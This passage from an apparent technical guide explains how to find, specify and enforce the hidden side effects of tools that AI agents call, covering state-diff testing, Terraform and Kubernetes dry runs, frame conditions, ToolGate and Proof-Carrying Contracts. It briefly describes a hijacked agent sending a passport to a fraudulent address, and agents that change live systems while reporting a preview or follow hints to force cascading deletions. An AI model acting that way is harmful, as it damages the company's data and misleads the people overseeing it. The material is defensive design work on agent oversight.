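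The same method can test an operation instead of an agent. The tester makes a single call in a full copy of the real system and uses the tool's declared effects as the list of expected changes. Any change in the diff that isn't on that list is a hidden side effect.

### How much thirty clean runs prove

A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that an effect occurs in a share *p* of the cases in which an agent will use the operation. If the test cases are an independent random sample of those cases, the probability that the effect never appears in *n* runs is:

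(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The largest rate that is still compatible with *n* clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
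|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 30 clean runs, an effect could still occur in about one call in ten. For an agent that makes 200 calls a day, that would mean 20 unexpected changes daily. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and even 1% is far too high for an operation that could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

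The formula also assumes varied cases. Business rules usually do the same thing under the same conditions, so 30 runs with one test customer are closer to one run than to 30. A sample of last month's calls gives no limit for situations that arise only at the end of the financial year.

Choosing test cases deliberately can be far more efficient than choosing them at random. In the asset-clearance example, a user loses clearance on receiving a fourth asset. If one user in 100 has exactly three assets, 30 randomly chosen users will include such a user only 26% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>). A tester who has read the rule, or suspects that the number of assets matters, can try users with two, three and four assets and find the effect on the second attempt. The conditions on a list made by reading are a good source of such cases.

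Repeating a test won't reveal effects on anything the snapshot leaves out. If the snapshot contains the company's database but not its file storage, the diff will never show a deleted file. Test systems also differ from production in ways that hide effects. Administrators often turn off email in them, and Atlassian's staging environment didn't contain the identifiers that caused the trouble. A test report should therefore state which tables and outside services the snapshot included, how long the tester waited and which conditions the tester didn't try.

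### An agent that experiments

In these tests, a person chooses the cases. Gao and colleagues automated that choice with two systems, E-Ledger and WorldAbduct, and tested them on World of Workflows.

E-Ledger is a harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and which calls it can make. Several agents and a program share the work:

- The task agent proposes a call and predicts the changes it will cause.
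- The policy-context agent collects the facts that the company's policies depend on, such as how many active incidents a user has.
- A program with the policies written as code decides whether to carry out the call, ask for more evidence or block it. The model can't bypass this decision.
- After the call, the state-tracking agent updates a ledger.

The ledger has two parts. One contains the current state of the records in the task, along with the evidence for each entry. The other contains hidden rules, each of which has the form:

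(*a*, *s*, *c*) → Δ*s*

This means that action *a* in state *s* causes the change Δ*s* if condition *c* holds. E-Ledger needs such rules because its policy check depends on accurate information. If a background workflow has lowered a user's clearance and the ledger still contains the old value, the program will approve a call that breaks a policy.

The store of rules is empty at first. WorldAbduct fills it by examining the records of training runs, including failed ones, in four ways:

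1. It compares the task agent's predictions and the ledger's entries with the tool responses.
2. It looks for facts that changed without a visible cause. If an article had no flag early in the run and has one later, an earlier call may have set it.
3. It examines why the policy program refused certain calls.
4. It checks whether the agent reached the goal, gave up too early or broke a policy unnoticed.

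Some of the results are simple improvements to the agents' instructions. A suspected hidden rule goes to another agent, which tests it in a fresh copy of the environment. This agent chooses its experiments one at a time and can take up to 50 actions for each hypothesis. It can accept the rule, revise it or leave it undecided, and only accepted rules enter the ledger.

### The assets that became more expensive

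Gao and colleagues describe one investigation step by step. The agent had to register six pieces of hardware at given prices, including a server at $10,500. All six calls succeeded, but none of the responses included the price. The benchmark's evaluator then reported that the server's stored cost was $12,575.

The evaluator stops at the first error, so it never checked the other five assets, which all cost less than $10,000. WorldAbduct took its silence to mean that those prices were correct, and guessed that the system increases costs above $10,000. To test this, the experimenting agent created assets at various prices in a fresh copy and read the stored values:

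| Price entered | Cost stored |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | $6,250 |
| $9,000 | $10,850 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,500 | $12,575 |
| $20,000 | $23,500 |

The results at $9,000 and $10,000 ruled out the threshold, and all the values fit one formula:

stored cost = 1.15 × entered price + 500

The system applied the increase about one second after it created the asset, so a state diff taken immediately could have missed it. The agent then set the server's cost back to $10,500 and the value stayed, so the rule applies to new assets but not to later corrections. After getting the same result with several hardware models, the agent stored the rule along with advice to read the cost after creating an asset and correct it if necessary.

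The agent also searched the platform's scripts for a rule that changes the cost of hardware and found none. Someone who relied on that search alone would have concluded that the price would not change. Reading the scripts and running experiments can each find effects that the other misses.

The experiment created an invented user and eleven assets that no one owned. In a live system this would have been a nuisance, and a real company's workflows might have ordered equipment or informed the accounts department. Experiments like this need a copy that nobody depends on, such as the World of Workflows environment, which the researchers clean up after each task.

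### Results with and without the learned rules

The shares of the 20 test tasks that the agents completed without breaking a policy were:

| Model | No harness | E-Ledger before learning | E-Ledger with WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

With policy checks before each call, three of the models improved little or not at all until they had learned from the training runs. The learning also changed the agents' instructions, so the table alone doesn't show how much the rules helped. To measure that, Gao and colleagues tested the finished system with GLM-5.3-Flash, removing one part at a time. Safe completion fell from 75% to 40% without the stored rules, to 65% without the tracking of current state and to 70% without the policy program.

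Running the experiments also helped. When WorldAbduct stored its hypotheses without testing them, GLM-5.3-Flash completed as many tasks as it did with testing but broke policies more often, and safe completion fell to 65%. Of 64 tests across the four models, 50 confirmed the original hypothesis, 8 confirmed a revised one and 6 were unresolved. Tests averaged 13 to 19 actions, depending on the model.

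The researchers then compared the stored rules with the benchmark's actual workflows. Of 54 recorded facts, 49 were correct and the other 5 were partly correct, with the right mechanism but the wrong conditions. For instance, one limited the automatic flagging of articles to drafts, so an agent that relied on it would not expect a published article to be flagged.

These 54 facts come from four separate ledgers, one for each model, so the same rule is counted several times. The count is strong evidence that an entry in a ledger can be trusted, but it covers only the rules that the models found, so it is no evidence that the ledger is complete.

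The other limits are more serious. The researchers used only 20 test tasks and ran each configuration once. The drop from 75% to 40% is a difference of seven tasks, and the advantage over MemoHarness, a method that learns from past runs without targeted experiments, was only one to three tasks per model. The test tasks were new variants of the ten types used in training, so the agents had already seen the rules they needed. While learning, WorldAbduct could inspect the system's stored data, which many companies would not allow, and it received an evaluator's verdict on each run. The finished system also cost two to five times as much per task as the same model without a harness.

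For a company with a good test copy, this is still a promising way to discover rules that no one has written down. A person can check the resulting draft ledger against the settings, which is easier than starting from nothing. Contract2Tool infers effects partly from recorded calls, so it also depends on someone having made those calls.

### Terraform plans

A preview doesn't require a copy, but it covers only the effects that the system calculates in advance. Terraform has one of the more thorough previews. *terraform plan command*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, explains that the command reads the current state of the existing servers, databases and other objects, compares it with the written configuration and lists the actions that would remove the differences. With the option `-detailed-exitcode`, it returns 0 if nothing would change and 2 if something would. A program can therefore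 stop an agent when a supposedly harmless edit produces a plan with changes.

A Terraform plan lists changes to the objects Terraform manages, but it doesn't simulate how other systems respond to those changes. For example, Amazon creates a database's automated backups itself, so a plan to remove the database probably wouldn't list them separately, even though they may be deleted with it.

Some configurations also contain provisioners, which are scripts that prepare a new server for use. HashiCorp explains in older documentation that a plan can't include what provisioners do, because they can in principle do anything. In its current documentation, it still warns that Terraform cannot predictably model their behaviour and recommends exhausting every alternative before using them. A provisioner's effects are therefore unknown even if the plan shows none.

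With `-refresh=false`, Terraform calculates the plan faster because it doesn't check the real objects first, but HashiCorp warns that the result may be incomplete or incorrect. Saving a plan to a file also writes passwords and other secrets from the configuration there in readable form, so an agent that attaches the file to a ticket for approval may disclose them.

### WhatIf and validate-only requests

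Many commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administrators, accept the option `-WhatIf`. The command then prints a line with the action and its target where it would otherwise have made the change. For example, this command names the folder that it would delete:

```powershell
Remove-Item C:\Projects -Recurse -WhatIf
```

The output is a single line, however many files the folder contains. That line would be enough to catch an agent about to delete the wrong folder, but it doesn't help anyone judge what depends on the contents. Similarly, a preview of deleting Dana's account lists the account but not the mailbox that disappears 30 days later.

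The developer of each command has to build in support for `-WhatIf`. A script may pass the option on to the PowerShell commands inside it but also start an ordinary program that doesn't support it. That program then makes real changes while the agent believes it is only running a preview.

Some APIs offer a validate-only request, which checks the inputs and often the caller's permissions without carrying out the operation. It can catch a missing field or an identifier that doesn't exist. However, a request that the system would accept can still be harmful. Atlassian's deletion API accepted the identifiers of both apps and sites, so a validate-only request for the 883 sites would presumably have reported no problem.

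### Dry runs in Kubernetes

Kubernetes goes further and processes almost the entire request when the caller adds `dryRun=All`. The server checks permissions, fills in defaults, merges the change with the existing object and validates the result. It then returns the object it would have stored, without saving it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, generated values such as names, identifiers, times and network addresses will probably differ in the real request.

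`?dryRun=All` prevents changes, but `?dryRun` without a value allows them. The responses to a real request and a dry run look alike, so an agent that leaves out `=All` may change the live system and then report a successful preview.

The dry run needs special precautions because preparing a request can have side effects. Many installations use admission webhooks, programs that Kubernetes contacts to check or alter an object before saving it. Such a program might reserve an address in another system each time Kubernetes contacts it. Built-in checks can also have side effects. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design document for dry runs, gives the example of quotas, where checking a request also reduces the remaining quota.

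Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains how developers declare this in a field called `sideEffects`:

| Declaration | Meaning | Result of a dry run |
|---|---|---|
| `None` | The webhook has no side effects | Kubernetes contacts the webhook |
| `NoneOnDryRun` | It may have side effects but leaves them out in a dry run | Kubernetes contacts it and marks the request as a dry run |
| Neither | Nobody has ruled out side effects | Kubernetes refuses the dry run |

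In the support forum post *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of the Elasticsearch database describes the case in the last row. All nine of the product's webhooks had the value "Unknown", so the dry run ended with an error. Refusing the dry run is inconvenient, but it is the right default because a refused preview does no damage. This default also makes the declaration more useful than MCP's labels, which a client may ignore. Like those labels, however, the declaration depends on the developer's honesty and care, because Kubernetes can't check whether a webhook marked `None` really leaves other systems unchanged.

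Most of the effects that a dry run misses happen after a change is saved. Kubernetes works through controllers, programs that watch for stored changes and react to them. When somebody deletes an object, for instance, the server first stores the time of the request. Outside controllers may then clean up related resources, at any time and in any order. A dry run stores nothing, so it doesn't trigger this cleanup, and the preview of the deletion doesn't show it.

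A Kubernetes dry run also requires the same permission as the real request, so a company can't use permissions alone to let an agent preview a deletion without letting it delete. The company would need a program between the agent and Kubernetes that passes on only requests with `dryRun=All`.

### Changes between the preview and the call

Even an accurate preview can be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose an agent previews an asset assignment at 10:00, when the user has two assets, and a person approves it at 10:20. If a colleague has assigned another asset in the meantime, the agent's call adds a fourth asset and lowers the user's clearance. HashiCorp warns of the same problem with Terraform and advises checking the final plan again before applying it.

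Terraform lets the user save a plan and apply exactly that plan later. This prevents Terraform from recalculating the plan and adding actions that nobody approved, but the approved actions may have different consequences by the time they run.

Kubernetes offers a version check for single objects, similar to the tags on calendar events. It rejects a replacement if somebody has changed the object since the caller read it. In the asset example, a version check on the new asset would not help, because the relevant change was to the user's other assets. The preview would have to record every fact its result depends on, and the system would have to check, just before the call, that none of those facts had changed.

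### Why a rollback can't recall an email

Database users have another kind of preview. They can start a transaction, run a statement, look at the result and then roll everything back:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 17;
SELECT count(*) FROM order_lines;
ROLLBACK;
```

Before the last line, the person running this can see that 200 order lines have gone and the stock has increased. Afterwards, the rows are back. This preview uses real data and includes foreign keys and ordinary triggers, so it would have revealed most of the cascade from customer 17. The preview may also make other users wait for the affected rows, and in PostgreSQL the rollback doesn't reset the counters that number new rows, so a rolled-back invoice can leave a gap in the numbering. The preview misses triggers that run only when a transaction is complete, because they never run.

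The more important limit concerns other systems. Imagine that the shop's software sends customers a farewell email when it deletes their accounts:

1. The transaction deletes the customer.
2. The software hands the email to a mail server, which delivers it.
3. The transaction rolls back.

Rolling back the transaction restores the customer's account because the database has kept the old rows. It can't recall the email, which has already been delivered and was sent by a mail server outside the transaction. The customer now has a working account and an email saying the account no longer exists. A payment, a text message or an order to a supplier would cause the same problem.

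A common remedy is to delay the effect. The software writes the email to a table of outgoing messages in the same transaction, and another program sends it after the transaction is complete. A rollback then removes the unsent message too. The message also appears in the state diff, where a tester or an approval program can read it. The company can do this only if it controls the software, and the remedy no longer applies once the message has been sent.

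*Cordon* (2026) extends this idea from a single transaction to an agent's whole task. It describes a trade-off between checking early, which can block an effect before it does damage, and checking later, which can examine more of what the agent did but may come too late for anything irreversible. Cordon therefore groups a task's changes and pending effects and sets a boundary before the irreversible ones. Delaying effects can stall the task, since an agent that needs a supplier's reply to continue can't wait until the end to send its question.

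Rolling back is easiest in an environment that only the agent uses. *Planarian* (2026) describes how an agent can use rollback there to try several approaches without one interfering with another, and to restore deleted files or undo faulty database entries. In a shared system, restoring this morning's snapshot would also erase the orders customers have placed since, but the confirmation emails would stay in their inboxes.

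## Writing an effect specification and deciding what the agent may call

An effect specification records everything an operation can change, when and under what conditions it can change it, and whether anyone can undo the change. It must be in a form that a program can check and a person can read. Programmers have long written similar specifications for individual procedures, and a company can reuse most of their parts for the tools it gives to agents.

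### Preconditions, postconditions and the frame

A precondition is what must hold before a call. Computer scientists write it together with the postcondition as a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare, who introduced the method in 1969:

{*P*} *operation* {*Q*}

This means that if *P* holds beforehand and the operation finishes, *Q* holds afterwards. For a tool that moves a maintenance window (the hours in which engineers may take a system offline), *P* could be "the window has not started" and *Q* could be "the window starts at the new time".

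The triple also holds for a tool that moves the window and cancels an approval, because *Q* concerns only the start time. If the state has ten other yes-or-no fields, 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 end states satisfy *Q*, and in only one of them are all ten fields unchanged. An operation can therefore satisfy its postcondition and still have any number of hidden side effects.

One remedy is to add "and this field stays the same" for every other field. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter give examples of specifications that become long, cumbersome and hard to change. They say the difficulty arises because there is no way to state that a procedure "changes nothing else", and relate it to the frame problem.

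A frame condition expresses this in one line. Let *M* be the set of fields that the operation may change, *s*(*x*) the value of field *x* before the call and *s*′(*x*) its value afterwards:

for every *x* ∉ *M*: *s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*)

A field in *M* may or may not change. Conditional effects specify when it does. For example, the approval lapses only if the window moves by more than two hours.

The tutorial for OpenJML, a program that checks Java code against written specifications, shows the difference with two counters. One procedure adds 1 to the first counter, and its postcondition is correct. A test sets both counters to zero and calls the procedure, but OpenJML can't prove that the second counter is still zero, because it assumes that a procedure may change everything unless a clause lists what it may change. The proof succeeds once the programmer adds a clause listing only the first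 counter. OpenJML's default is safer for an undocumented tool than the opposite assumption, which people usually make when they read tool descriptions.

OpenJML also forbids a procedure from writing to an unlisted field, even if the value stays the same. This strictness is useful for business software too, because some triggers run whenever a program writes to a record, even if the value doesn't change.

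Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has a similar `modifies` clause. The verifier rejects a procedure if it calls another that may change objects the first isn't allowed to change. A procedure's clause therefore has to cover any changes to existing objects that the procedures it calls may make. No verifier can enforce this for a tool whose effects continue in another company's system, so whoever writes an effect specification has to rely on reading, tests and the provider's documentation.

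Dafny's rule also has an exception that would be dangerous for business systems. According to Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference*, a procedure may modify objects it created without listing them. This is harmless inside a program, because nothing else was using those objects before. But in a business system, new records include emails, invoices and deadlines, and 78 of the 88 changes in the ServiceNow incident update were newly created values. An effect specification should therefore list what an operation creates as well as what it modifies.

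Other people keep changing a live system, so the frame condition can't guarantee that a field outside *M* will stay the same, only that the call won't change it. Testers can check this with a control copy.

### A worked example: `move_maintenance_window`

The following company and tool are invented. The company runs an online shop, and its engineers plan to upgrade the order database on Saturday from 22:00 to 02:00. An agent has a tool named `move_maintenance_window` with two inputs, `window_id` and `new_start`, and this description:

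> Moves a maintenance window to a new start time.

Reading the company's rules and running the tool in a test copy reveals three further kinds of change: it shifts jobs that depend on the window, can cancel the approval for the work, and can extend contractors' temporary access. In the style of a `modifies` clause, the core of the specification is:

```
move_maintenance_window(w, new_start)
  requires  w has not started, and new_start is in the future
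  modifies  w.start, w.end, w.approval,
            the start of each job linked to w,
            the expiry of each temporary access linked to w
  creates   an email to each member of the change board
  ensures   w.start = new_start
  ensures   w is as long as before
```

The change board is the group of five people who approve risky work. The complete record adds the conditions, the timing, who is affected and how the authors know:

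| Effect | Condition | When | Who or what it reaches | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The window's start and end move | Always | At once | The engineers doing the work | Yes, by moving the window back | Code and tests |
| Linked jobs move by the same amount | The job has not started | At once | The teams that own the jobs | Yes, by moving the window back before a job starts | Rule 118; tests with no, one and three jobs |
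| The approval goes from "approved" to "pending" | The new start is more than 2 hours from the approved one | At once | The change board, and the engineers, who can't start without approval | Only by a new approval | Rule 204; tests with moves of 1, 2 and 3 hours, and with two moves of 90 minutes |
| Each board member gets an email | The approval lapses | Within 5 minutes | Five people | No | A stand-in mail server in the test copy |
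| Temporary access lasts until one hour after the new end | The access is linked to the window, and the new end is later | Within 15 minutes | The contractors and the order database | Only by the security team | Tests with later and earlier moves; no matching rule found |

The two 90-minute moves test whether an agent could keep the approval by moving the window in small steps. It can't, because rule 204 compares each new time with the approved time, not the previous one.

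The rest of the record covers the tool as a whole:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Everything else in the scheduler, the approval system and the access directory, compared with a control copy over 48 hours |
| Unknown | Whether the company that hosts the public status page emails customers when a public window moves; which program extends the access |
| Owner | The infrastructure team |
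| Tested on | Scheduler version 4.2, test copy of 1 December 2026 |
| Check again | After any scheduler upgrade or change to rule 118 or 204, and by 1 March 2027 at the latest |

The column on undoing is easy to get wrong. The obvious way to reverse a move is to call the tool again with the old time. Suppose that the agent moves the window from Saturday to Tuesday and returns it an hour later:

| | At first | After the move to Tuesday | After the move back |
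|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Sat 22:00 to Sun 02:00 | Tue 22:00 to Wed 02:00 | Sat 22:00 to Sun 02:00 |
| Backup before the work | Sat 21:00 | Tue 21:00 | Sat 21:00 |
| Approval | Approved | Pending | Pending |
| Contractors' access ends | Sun 03:00 | Wed 03:00 | Wed 03:00 |

The calendar looks the same as before, but the engineers can't start work on Saturday, and two contractors can access the order database for 72 hours longer than intended. The tool extends access when a window moves later but doesn't shorten it when the window moves earlier.

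The agent doesn't need the rule numbers or the test dates. Its description could be:

> Moves a planned maintenance window and all jobs linked to it. If the new start is more than 2 hours from the approved one, the approval lapses, each member of the change board gets an email, and work can't begin until the board approves it again. If the window ends later, linked temporary access lasts longer too. Moving the window back doesn't restore the approval or the earlier end of access. Customers may get an email if the window is public. Call `get_window_links` first to see which jobs, approval and access are affected.

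The description now lists all the known effects, so an agent that reads it can take them into account. It also includes instructions for finding out which effects apply to a particular window.

### Inferring contracts from documentation and traces

Writing records by hand is slow if a company has hundreds of tools. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested whether language models can infer a simpler kind of record, called a contract, that lists what a tool requires, what it produces, a risk label and sometimes a cost. The model receives the tool's name, description, input schema and documentation, and traces that record a task's state before and after a call. A program then translates the model's answer into a fixed vocabulary and rejects invalid entries.

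The study used 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. At each step, a filter used the contracts to show the agent only the tool that the task needed next. The results are averages for four models:

| Tools the agent sees | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 26,172 |
| The five best keyword matches | 62.0% | 4,482 |
| One, chosen with hand-written contracts | 99.0% | 2,532 |
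| One, chosen with inferred contracts | 98.0% | 2,528 |

When the strongest model inferred the contracts from documentation alone, the filter showed the right tool in 84% of 283 steps. This rose to all 283 when the model also had traces. For instance, several models inferred from the documentation that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the traces showed that the search had supplied the identifier of one particular event, which the next tool needed.

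The "effects" in these contracts are outputs that later steps need. A contract for the maintenance tool would probably be "requires a window and a new time; produces an updated window; high risk". It would omit the lapsed approval unless somebody had already added approvals to the vocabulary. The tools also returned simulated results, so no call could damage anything. The 98% is therefore good evidence that inferred contracts help an agent choose its next tool, but little evidence about hidden harm.

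The risk labels were less reliable than the rest. In the tests without traces, they matched the reference labels only 63 to 67% of the time on average. Suresh Babu and Iyer recommend that people review contracts for tools that send, delete or share things, because the risk depends on permissions, company policy and what the user wants.

A company could still use the method to draft effect specifications, but it would have to give the model complete state diffs instead of a short list of task variables. The draft would omit effects that never occurred in the recorded calls, so somebody would still have to read the rules.

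### ToolGate: checking the result

A record is more useful if a program enforces it. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool a contract in the form of a Hoare triple. ToolGate keeps its own list of trusted facts and processes each call in four steps:

1. It checks the precondition against the trusted facts and skips the tool if the precondition doesn't hold.
2. It runs the tool.
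3. It checks the postcondition against the result that the tool returns.
4. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the trusted facts. Otherwise it discards the result and tries another tool.

This helped agents finish more tasks. With GPT-5.2, average success on three groups of tasks with real MCP servers was 57.0%, compared with 36.0% for a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Success fell to 46.2% without the postcondition check and to 52.5% without the precondition check. On these tasks, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of attempted calls, 17.6% before running the tool and 11.8% afterwards. More than half of the rejections after running the tool were for empty results, which often came with a success code.

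For a tool that only looks things up, discarding a bad result is enough. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service leaves out the humidity, so ToolGate discards the result and calls another service. But a tool that changes something has already made the change by step 3. If `move_maintenance_window` moved the window but returned an incomplete confirmation, ToolGate would discard the confirmation and keep the old time among its trusted facts. It might then call a second tool that makes the change again.

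ToolGate's guarantee depends on every contract being sound, which here means that an accepted result leads to a consistent list of trusted facts. A consistent list can still leave out the lapsed approval, because the postcondition applies to the returned result and not to the company's systems. The list also becomes outdated if a colleague changes something without going through ToolGate.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts: checking before the call

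*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) puts the decisive check before the call. The people involved first agree on constraints that must always hold. For every call, the agent must then supply a mathematical proof that the call can't break them. The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock, which checks the proof and runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

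Their main example is an agent that books a family's trip. It may spend at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. When the agent receives a fraudulent email requesting the passport, it tries to send the passport to the address in the email. No valid proof exists for that call, so the Airlock blocks it without having to detect the fraud.

The proof relies on a model of the tool, *D*, which lists every state *s*′ that a call with input *i* might lead to from state *s*. If *C* is the constraint, the agent has to prove:

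for every *s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′)

It also has to prove that the model includes at least one possible outcome, because an empty model would make the formula true for any constraint. If the agent can see only part of the state, the proof must hold for every state compatible with what the agent sees.

Suppose the shop adopts the constraint "no contractor has access to the order database after Monday". If the model of `move_maintenance_window` includes the extended access, the agent can't prove that a move to Tuesday is safe, and the Airlock blocks it. If the model leaves the extension out, the agent can easily write a proof that is valid for the incomplete model. The Airlock accepts the proof, and the contractors keep their access until Wednesday.

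Ciliberto and colleagues prove, in Lean-checked proofs, that the constraints hold whatever the agent does, even if someone has hijacked it. The theorem assumes that the model covers every state the tool can reach, including states during the call and changes that outsiders make in the meantime. Protecting the real world also requires that the recorded state describe the world correctly and that the constraints be sufficient for the protection people want. A model may include outcomes that never happen, which is safe but can block useful calls.

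Both methods need someone to find the effects first. An effect specification is a natural starting point for the model *D*, and its list of unknowns shows where the guarantee stops. Ciliberto and colleagues also propose that someone handle each unproved assumption by taking responsibility for it, reducing the risk through tests or monitoring, or knowingly accepting the risk. For the unknown about the status page, the shop could get a written commitment from the provider that moving a window sends no email.

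### Allow, check, ask or withhold

A company can use the record to make one of four decisions about a call. The last column applies them to the invented tool:

| Decision | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent can undo every effect that applies, and no unknown applies | Moving an internal window by one hour when no temporary access is linked to it |
| Check the state first | A serious effect depends on something the agent can look up | Moving any internal window before the agent knows what is linked to it |
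| Ask a person | An effect changes other people's access, approvals or data, or nobody can undo it | Moving the upgrade from Saturday to Tuesday |
| Withhold | An unknown could be serious, so nobody could make an informed decision | Moving a public window before the status-page provider has answered |

The decision depends on the call as well as the tool, since the same tool appears in all four rows. Checking the state is a temporary decision, and once the agent has the answer, the call moves to one of the other three rows. A program between the agent and the tool should make the decision, because an agent that overlooks an effect will also overlook the need to ask about it.

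The person who approves a call should see the effects that apply to it. "Allow `move_maintenance_window`?" gives them almost nothing to judge. The program can fill in the conditions and numbers from the current state:

> Move the order-database upgrade from Saturday 22:00 to Tuesday 22:00?
> - Three linked jobs also move by three days.
> - The change board's approval lapses. Its five members get an email and have to approve the work again.
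> - Two contractors keep access to the database until Wednesday 03:00 instead of Sunday 03:00.
>
> Moving the window back will not reverse the last two effects.

The approver also needs authority over the effects. An engineer who is allowed to move the window might not be allowed to extend a contractor's access, so the program should send that part of the question to the security team. If something relevant changes before the call runs, the program has to recalculate the list and ask again.

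Whether asking is worth the trouble is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that a call does serious damage, *L* the cost of the damage, *q* the share of damaging calls that the person would stop, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking pays if:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

If an interruption costs €5, the damage would cost €10,000 and the person would notice half of the bad calls, asking for approval saves money on average when *p*, the probability that a call causes the damage, is above 5 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 0.1%. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 clean test runs to show that *p* is below 0.1%. Few companies will run that many, so a clean test record alone rarely justifies removing the approval step when the damage is expensive and irreversible. Reading the rules takes much less effort and can justify removing the step if it shows that the effect can't occur under certain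 conditions.

### Changing the tool instead

Sometimes it is easier to remove a hidden side effect than to document it. Developers can do this in several ways.

An explicit flag lets the caller choose whether the side effect happens. PostgreSQL will not delete a table that other objects depend on unless the caller adds `CASCADE`. The maintenance tool could have an input `extend_access` that is off by default. The caller could then see the effect among the inputs, and the tool would not extend access if the input were left blank.

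However, a flag alone may not stop an agent. PostgreSQL's error message lists the dependent objects and includes a hint to add `CASCADE`, which an agent trying to finish its task may follow. A better design sends the list of dependent objects to the program that makes the decisions and treats a call with the flag as a separate operation that needs its own approval. For large deletions, it could also require the caller to supply the expected number of records. If an agent expects to delete 1 row but the database would remove 243, the call would fail.

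Recoverable deletion, which Railway and Atlassian extended after their accidents, changes the entry under "can anyone undo it?". The record then also needs to include how long the waiting period lasts, who can restore the data, which connected data comes back with it, and what stops working in the meantime. The tool's response should include the date of the final deletion so that neither an agent nor a person tries to delete the same thing again. Recoverable deletion is unsuitable where the law or a contract requires the company to erase data immediately.

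Narrower tools are often the best solution for agents. The shop could keep `move_maintenance_window` for its engineers and give the agent a tool called `adjust_internal_window`, which refuses a call in any of these cases:

- The new start is more than two hours from the approved one.
- The window is public.
- The window would end later and has temporary access linked to it.

The only effects left are on the window and its jobs, and two sentences are enough to describe them. The tool's code has to check the three conditions when it is called, because if they are only in the description, the agent can still make the call when they aren't met.

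Narrowing a tool also lets the shop derive the new tool's record from the old one by removing the effects whose conditions can no longer occur. Ciliberto and colleagues restrict tools in the same way, by adding a precondition and leaving the operation's code unchanged. They show that a proof that the model covers all the original tool's effects also applies to the restricted one. The shop only has to test whether the new tool refuses the calls it should.

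Splitting tools increases their number, which can make it harder for an agent to choose the right one. In the Contract2Tool tests, agents that saw all 100 tools completed about a fifth fewer tasks than those that saw only the next tool. A company that splits its tools should therefore show each agent only the ones its task requires.

### When the record goes out of date

A record can become wrong the same day it is written if an administrator adds a business rule. A detailed but outdated record may be worse than a one-line description, because people have more reason to trust it. A company can't completely prevent records from becoming outdated, but it can limit how long a wrong one stays in use.

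The triggering graph is the most direct way to find which records to recheck after a rule changes. Ciliberto and colleagues describe the same idea for outside services. If a payment provider changes its access policy, one can trace which guarantees relied on the old policy and review only those.

A company can also compare the record with what happens in real use. After each call, or once a night, a program reads the audit log and looks for changes outside the listed set *M*. If a call caused one, the program suspends the tool's "allow" status and informs the owner. The agent doesn't need access to the log. If a new rule affects one call in 50, the comparison will discover it after 50 calls on average. By then the effect has happened at least once, so this method suits effects that somebody can undo, but not the loss of a company's only backup. It also can't detect effects in systems whose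 logs the company doesn't receive.

The expiry date covers changes that both methods miss. After that date, the program should stop allowing calls automatically and ask a person to approve each one, noting that the record is out of date. This gives the owner a reason to renew the record. An owner who doesn't have time to renew 100 records can start with those for tools whose effects are irreversible or reach many people. For tools that really only read data, the owner needs to do little more than confirm that this is still true.

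### When nobody reads the record

Giving an agent the full specification of every tool would be a mistake. Long documents often go unread, and the models in the World of Workflows tests also missed more in long records.

The full record for the maintenance tool fills two tables, but only its owner and the people who recheck it need all of it. The agent gets one paragraph, and the approver gets a list of the effects of a single call. A program can produce the approver's list from the record, but somebody should compare the agent's paragraph with the record whenever either changes. Otherwise the company will have two descriptions that disagree, as Microsoft did with nested groups.

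Approvers will still stop reading if the questions come too often. The founder of HTTPie proposed showing no warning when nothing would be lost, and conditional effects make this possible. If an engineer approves 40 moves a day and 38 of them affect only the window and its jobs, the program should allow those 38 and ask about the other two. A company can check whether people read the questions by tracking how many they refuse and how quickly they answer. If they approve every request within two seconds, the approval step isn't protecting anything, and the company should ask about fewer requests or give the agent a narrower tool.
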